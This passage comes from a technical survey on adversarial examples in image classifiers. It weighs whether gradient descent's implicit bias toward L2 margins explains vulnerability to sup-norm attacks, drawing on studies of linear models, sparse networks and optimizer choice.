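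When the output grows a hundredfold, a parameter with rate 1 also grows a hundredfold, but one with rate 1/2 grows only tenfold. Late in training, the fast parameters therefore make up nearly all of the norm. Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the exponential loss converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimize the L2 norm of the highest-rate parameters, subject to signed outputs of at least 1.

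The other parameters carry no penalty. The result assumes that the loss has fallen far enough to guarantee correct classification, that the suitably rescaled parameters converge, and that the network cannot separate the data without the highest-rate parameters.

Their example is a linear classifier of two balls. The balls have radius r and centres μ and −μ, where μ has length 1, and the classifier has to separate every point of one ball from every point of the other. If each weight is a single parameter, training finds the L2 max-margin classifier, which points along μ and leaves a gap of 1 − r between each ball and the boundary. Now let some weights be products of two or more parameters. These have lower rates, so training minimizes only the norm of the remaining weights. Let ρ be the length of the part of μ that lies in the cheap coordinates. For r greater than ρ, the gap becomes

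√(1 − ρ²/r²) × (√(1 − ρ²) − √(r² − ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.5 this gives the following Euclidean distances.

| Radius of the balls | All weights single parameters | Some weights products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.05 |

Below a radius of about 0.6, the mixed parameterization does worse as the balls shrink, even though smaller balls are easier to separate. As the radius r falls toward ρ, the coordinates that need less parameter norm are almost enough to separate the balls on their own, so training moves nearly all the weight onto them. A boundary that uses only those coordinates is at distance ρ from each centre, so its gap to the balls is ρ − r, which is zero when r = ρ. The mixed and single-layer classifiers are both linear and both fit the data, but the mixed one loses nearly all of the L2 margin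 that a single layer would have kept.

In simulations by Kunin and colleagues, gradient flow followed these formulas. Once r fell below ρ, training discarded the highest-rate weight and the gap recovered, then collapsed again when the next weight became unnecessary. They conjecture that this cascade occurs generally, but caution that such late effects can require a loss lower than ordinary training reaches.

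In networks that normalize their last hidden layer, the limiting problem involves only the final layer's weights and bias. It rewards separation between the hidden representations of the classes and does not penalize earlier layers for amplifying small differences between inputs.

### One input coordinate and many Fourier features

*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies a model in which this stretching is explicit. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, so the choice of attack norm again makes no difference. The model is linear in its features, which are a constant and sines and cosines of x at many frequencies. Training picks the weights with the smallest L2 norm that fit the labels, as gradient descent from zero does for the squared loss. The labels contain no errors, and the attacker can change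 x but not the features directly.

In the simplest version, the n training points are evenly spaced and every label is +1, so the constant function 1 fits them perfectly and is perfectly robust. If n is even, the waves cos(nπx), cos(2nπx), cos(3nπx), ... also equal 1 at every training point. In signal processing, these waves are called aliases of the constant. As with the noise coordinates in the one-signal model, spreading weight over many of them keeps the L2 norm small.

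Take 100 training points and 200,000 features, which include 1,000 aliases, and let the model favour the constant by scaling up its feature so that its squared size is 200 times that of the others. The solution is then

f(x) = 0.091 + 0.00091 × (sum of the 1,000 aliases).

At a training point, all the aliases equal 1 and f(x) is 1. Almost everywhere else they cancel and f(x) is close to 0.09, which is a poor estimate of 1 but has the right sign. Just beside each training point, though, the sum of the aliases turns strongly negative and f(x) falls to about −0.11. These dips cover only about 0.07 percent of the line, so a random new input almost never lands in one.

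The training points are 2/n = 0.02 apart, so every x is within 0.01 of a training point and the dips on either side of it, and an attacker can fool the classifier on every input with a change of at most 0.01. In general, if the model has n^p features and the squared size of the constant feature is about n^(p−q) times that of the others, with q between 1 and p, then the error on new inputs goes to zero as n grows, while the error under perturbations of size 2/n goes to 1. For q below 1, the constant feature keeps most of the weight and both errors go to zero. The exact calculation needs evenly spaced points, but simulations with random points gave similar results.

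The brittle solution is also the L2 max-margin classifier in feature space, because by symmetry all training points enter it with the same positive coefficient. In the example its margin there is about 33, compared with 10 for the constant function. Large distances between features need not mean large distances between inputs. Moving x by 0.000014, from a training point to the middle of the nearest dip, shifts the fastest alias by more than two-thirds of a cycle.

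For a single-layer linear classifier, any norm of the weights that training minimizes is the dual of some attack norm. The norm of all the parameters of a ReLU network, the norm of only the fastest-growing ones, and the norm of the Fourier weights have no corresponding attack norm on the input. These norms are defined on parameters or feature weights, while the attacker perturbs the input. How the two relate depends on the architecture and the data, which is why Min and Vidal could align them by changing only the activation.

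## Whether the mismatch appears in classifiers trained on real images

A mismatch of norms could explain why trained image classifiers are easy to fool, but only if four claims hold:

- Training brings a classifier close to the one with the largest Euclidean margin.
- On the images in question, that classifier has a much smaller sup-norm margin than another classifier could have.
- Deep networks behave in the same way.
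- The lost sup-norm margin accounts for much of the vulnerability that researchers observe.

For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent provably approaches the largest Euclidean margin, although extremely slowly. The one-point bound shows that this can lose almost all of the sup-norm margin on some data. Images may not be data of that kind, and most image classifiers are not linear, so the rest of the explanation depends on experiments.

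### Threes and sevens

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from sevens in MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The worst sup-norm attack of size 0.25, which follows the signs of the weights, raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. People can still read the altered digits, since most MNIST pixels are close to either 0 or 1.

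This experiment demonstrates fragility but doesn't identify its cause. It doesn't compare the classifier with a linear classifier trained for a different norm, and the test error of 1.6 percent doesn't establish whether any linear classifier separates the training images, as the theorems require. The perturbation is also large in the L2 norm, with a length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, needed an L2 length of only 4.6 to make a linear support vector machine misclassify 99 percent of the same kind of digits. Their classifier was different, but a sup-norm attack of 0.25 is clearly large enough to defeat a linear classifier that has no special weakness in the sup norm.

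Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made the missing comparison in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They repeated the task with L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, with adversarial training, and with weights set to the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven. The table also includes the original result for ordinary training.

| Linear classifier | Error on unaltered digits | Error under a sign attack of 0.25 |
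| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of the class averages, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| L2 penalty of strength 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty of strength 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training against the sign attack | about 4% | 29% |

At the same error on unaltered digits, the error rate under attack is 21 percentage points lower with the L1 penalty than with the L2 penalty, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the L2 penalty alone removes 35 of the 70 points between ordinary and adversarial training, so half of that improvement came from fitting the training images less closely, without any change of norm.

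Both penalties are also far too strong for the max-margin theorems to apply. A classifier with 785 parameters and 4 percent test error almost certainly misclassifies some of its roughly 12,000 training images. The comparison is therefore between two heavily regularized classifiers rather than the L1 and L2 max-margin solutions.

No linear classifier in these experiments came close to withstanding the attack. Even with a penalty of strength 32, the L1 classifier had a 25 percent error rate. If some linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.25 on every training image, adversarial training could drive its loss to zero, and such a small model would then be unlikely to fail on 29 percent of new images. The largest sup-norm margin on threes and sevens is therefore probably well below 0.25, and much of the original 99 percent error rate reflects the overlap between the digits at this attack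 size.

Galloway and colleagues still prefer the L2 penalty, because the alternatives put large weights on few pixels. They defeated the adversarially trained classifier by setting about 20 pixels with the most extreme weights to 1, while the ordinary classifier resisted this attack well. The same trade-off appears in the linear theory, where the classifier with the largest sup-norm margin can have a small L1-attack margin.

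Guo and colleagues tested linear classifiers on images of the digits 1 and 7. They repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights by absolute value and retrained the rest. Under sup-norm attacks of size 0.1, sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate, until so few weights remained that accuracy on unaltered digits fell as well. The average L2 distance to the decision boundary did not improve, and fell slightly in the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001. The one-signal model behaves the same way. This experiment is probably the clearest sign in real images that ordinary training gives up sup-norm margin unnecessarily.

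None of these studies computes the margin ratio on images, so they do not show how much sup-norm margin gradient descent gives up. For a separable pair of digits, computing the ratio requires solving only two standard convex optimization problems.

### The linearity hypothesis

If a linear model has n weights with average size m, a sup-norm attack of size ε can change its output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. From this and the failure of logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Common components such as ReLU units behave linearly over large regions, which makes networks easier to train.

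"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Its evidence is that a single step along the sign of the input gradient usually fools them. On MNIST, an attack of size 0.25 gave a maxout network (whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions) an error rate of 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A strongly curved function would be harder to fool with one step, because the gradient at the original image would be a poor guide to the output further away.

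Tanay and Griffin object that the output on the original image also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and trained a linear support vector machine on each version, with a little noise added to both. The L2 length of the perturbation needed for 99 percent error rose from 4.6 to 31, but dividing it by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 in both cases. The classifier for the larger images had 51 times as many weights for an attacker to exploit, but each new pixel also carried some of the signal.

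They also constructed images on which a linear classifier has no such weakness. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class gave nearly equal weights to all pixels on the right and almost no weight to those on the left. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which means changing every pixel there by 0.5. No classifier can be robust to larger changes, because a change of 0.5 already makes the two classes look alike. The signal in these images is dense and uniform in strength, and for such signals the L2 solution has a margin ratio close to 1.

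Faghri and colleagues use the theory of implicit bias to answer the hypothesis, writing that "linear models are not inherently weak". They add that a linear model can be robust, to a degree that depends on the data, if its training method, penalty and parameterization suit the attack. The results on threes and sevens fit this view. Changing the penalty reduced the error under attack by 21 points, and the errors that remained under every method reflect the data.

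The two explanations imply different remedies. If linearity causes the vulnerability, networks have to become less linear. If the cause is instead which linear solution training selects, a different optimizer or penalty should help, because a network that is almost linear around each image can still be robust if its input gradient has a small L1 norm.

### Changing the optimizer in a neural network

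Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases to tell twos from sevens, using random subsets of MNIST. In ordinary training, gradient descent and sign gradient descent did about equally well on unaltered test images. This result doesn't show whether the networks were equally vulnerable to sup-norm perturbations.

For networks trained and tested under sup-norm attacks of size 0.2, sign descent had an accuracy 4.11 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, averaged over three random seeds. Both methods reached 100 percent accuracy on the attacked training images, so the difference came from which perfect fit each one found. Sign descent avoided robust overfitting, but gradient descent did not.

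The optimizer therefore affects a network's robustness, but not as linear theory suggests. Under that theory, sign descent is the recommended choice only against L1 attacks, yet in the ReLU network it was more robust than gradient descent to sup-norm attacks. The theory of homogeneous networks suggests that the two methods will reach different solutions, but it does not predict which will be more robust.

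In convolutional networks with biases, trained on all ten digits, the order reversed and gradient descent did better. Its advantage grew with fewer training images and larger attacks. This result makes it hard to argue that gradient descent's preference for small L2 norms is generally harmful under sup-norm attacks.

A newer comparison on colour photographs found similar results. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against sup-norm attacks of size 8/255. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. Every column except the last is for the most robust checkpoint during training.

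| Optimizer | No attack | Sup norm, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Sup norm, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 78.6 | 45.8 | 58.2 | 8.1 | 41.7 |
| Muon | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 10.2 | 43.7 |
| AdamW | 65.2 | 39.6 | 47.8 | 10.1 | 38.6 |

AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, had the lowest accuracy under sup-norm attacks. This matches the linear theory, in which Adam favours the margin against L1 attacks, but the low score reflects a less accurate network rather than a special weakness in the sup norm. AdamW also did much worse on unaltered images. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 61 percent correctly under the sup-norm attack, compared with 58 percent for stochastic gradient descent and 56 percent for Muon.

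Both experiments use adversarial training, which favors low sensitivity to sup-norm perturbations on top of any bias from the optimizer. They are therefore weak evidence about ordinarily trained networks, where the mismatch should be largest.

Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network leads to the classifier that best withstands perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is bounded. If deep convolutional networks had a useful version of this bias, they should resist such perturbations. But when the researchers attacked leading CIFAR-10 models from a public robustness benchmark with a bound of 20/255, the models lost almost all their accuracy. This doesn't disprove the bias, since the largest possible margin could itself be small, but it gives no evidence that the bias protects models in practice.

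The second reason is that TRADES, a method that penalizes a network for changing its output under attack, became less robust on CIFAR-10 as Faghri and colleagues reduced the penalty, whereas linear classifiers do best with vanishingly small penalties. They suspect that larger networks and longer training would bring back the linear pattern, but they didn't test this.

### Sparse networks

If ordinary networks spread too much weight over weak inputs, making their weights sparse should help against sup-norm attacks and do little for L2 robustness, as it does in linear classifiers. In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. At a strength of 0.0025, the network could not get below 5 percent error even on its training set, and weaker penalties gave no regularization benefit. Adversarial training, by contrast, reduced the error under the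 sign attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent in a larger maxout network. Galloway and colleagues note that Goodfellow and colleagues report only one result from the L1 experiment.

Guo and colleagues had more success by pruning. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks became more robust to both sup-norm and L2 attacks as weights were removed, up to a point. They also penalized the L1 norm of the activations in a fully connected network on MNIST. When the share of silent neurons feeding its last layer rose from 45 to 76 percent, accuracy under the sign attack rose from 28.6 to 39.9 percent, and the average L2 distance to the boundary rose from 1.32 to 1.59. At 95 percent, both measures were below their starting values.

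Gains in both norms suggest a cause other than the mismatch. Guo and colleagues attribute them to a smaller Lipschitz constant, since removing weights lowers an upper bound on how fast the output can change in either norm. They also mention two studies from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning and robustness.

Heavily compressed networks behaved differently from moderately pruned ones:

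| MNIST network | Weights equal to zero | Accuracy under the sign attack | Average L2 distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, original | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected, compressed | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional, original | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional, compressed | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The fully connected network became more robust to sup-norm perturbations and less robust to L2 perturbations, as expected if there is a mismatch. The convolutional network became less robust to both. Its filters are already local, so it may have had less unnecessary weight to lose, but one pair of networks isn't enough to establish this.

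In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) placed the sparsity in a fixed first layer. They reduced each image to between 100 and 200 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across the data. They compared this with sparse PCA, in which each sum uses only about 5 percent of the pixels, and trained a small ReLU network on the output of each, without adversarial training.

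On MNIST, with a one-step sup-norm attack of size 0.1, accuracy was above 95 percent with sparse PCA and below 80 percent with ordinary PCA. At size 0.2, it was around 70 percent with sparse PCA and near chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better under multi-step attacks and in tests on greyscale images of airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10.

The effect can be so large because dense components can have much larger L1 norms than sparse ones. Both methods give each component's weights an L2 norm of 1. A component that uses 39 of the 784 pixels then has an L1 norm of at most √39, about 6, while one that uses all of them can reach 28. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can therefore shift a dense component's value up to about 4.5 times as far as that of the most exposed sparse one.

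The same argument gives sparse PCA no advantage under L2 attacks. Ordinary PCA produces perpendicular components of length 1, so it never lengthens a perturbation. Sparse components of length 1 need not be perpendicular, so the layer can lengthen some perturbations. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also lowers the L2 bound, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. They measured a smaller benefit under L2 attacks than under sup-norm attacks, using sizes from 0.01 to 0.2 in both norms. On MNIST, an L2 perturbation of size 0.2 is only 1/28 as long as the longest sup-norm perturbation of size 0.2, so the L2 tests covered much weaker attacks.

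This experiment is the best evidence that dense weights make ordinarily trained nonlinear networks more vulnerable to sup-norm perturbations. However, the images are small, and the experiment compares only two fixed projections, so training did not shape the first layer. It shows that dense input weights can cause vulnerability, but not that gradient descent's implicit bias produces them in standard networks.

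### Small L2 perturbations

Standard networks also fail under small L2 perturbations, and a mismatch between the L2 norm and the sup norm can't explain this. If training found the largest Euclidean margin in input space, the networks would resist L2 attacks best. Szegedy and colleagues found their original adversarial examples by searching for the change with the smallest L2 norm.

Many sup-norm attacks are also small in the L2 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, by changing each colour value by about one of 255 brightness steps. For a 224 × 224 image with values between 0 and 1, this change has an L2 length of at most about 1.5, while an image of medium brightness has a length of about 190. A network with a large L2 margin on such images would have withstood the attack regardless of its sup-norm margin.

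Tanay and Griffin found that linear support vector machines with little regularization had strong L2 adversarial examples, while heavily regularized ones approached the classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average. They attribute the difference to the boundary tilting along directions in which the images hardly vary, which lets it classify a few difficult training images correctly. This tilt barely changes the accuracy but moves the boundary close to most images. The L2 max-margin classifier can therefore leave the typical image much closer to the boundary than a classifier that gets some training images wrong.

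The mismatch could still explain part of the vulnerability. A network may have a small L2 margin for other reasons and lose additional sup-norm margin because its input gradients are dense. The results with sparse PCA and the compressed fully connected network support this possibility, but it is a more modest claim than the original explanation because it no longer accounts for the small L2 margin.

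Another possible reply is that the attack norm clearly matters in deep networks. Yan and colleagues also trained the residual network against L1 attacks, and against a random mixture of sup-norm and L1 attacks, using stochastic gradient descent:

| Trained against | No attack | Sup norm, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sup-norm attacks | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% |
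| L1 attacks | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% |

Protection against one norm gives little protection against the other, as in the linear examples. But training against both norms, rather than just one, lowered accuracy by only five points under sup-norm attacks and one point under L1 attacks, and gave the best L2 accuracy. The network evidently had room to improve in several norms at once, which would be surprising if its main limitation were having to choose between them.

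The defender can also redefine the mismatch as one between the norm of a network's parameters and distances between inputs. This can explain failures under both norms, as it does for two-layer ReLU networks on nearly perpendicular data. But it loses the prediction that made the original explanation testable, that replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm should recover the lost robustness.

The most direct test of that prediction would be to train networks without adversarial training, using coordinate descent, which is the best method against sup-norm attacks according to linear theory, and then attack them. Tsilivis and colleagues used sign descent instead because they found networks easier to train with it than with any other steepest descent method except gradient descent.
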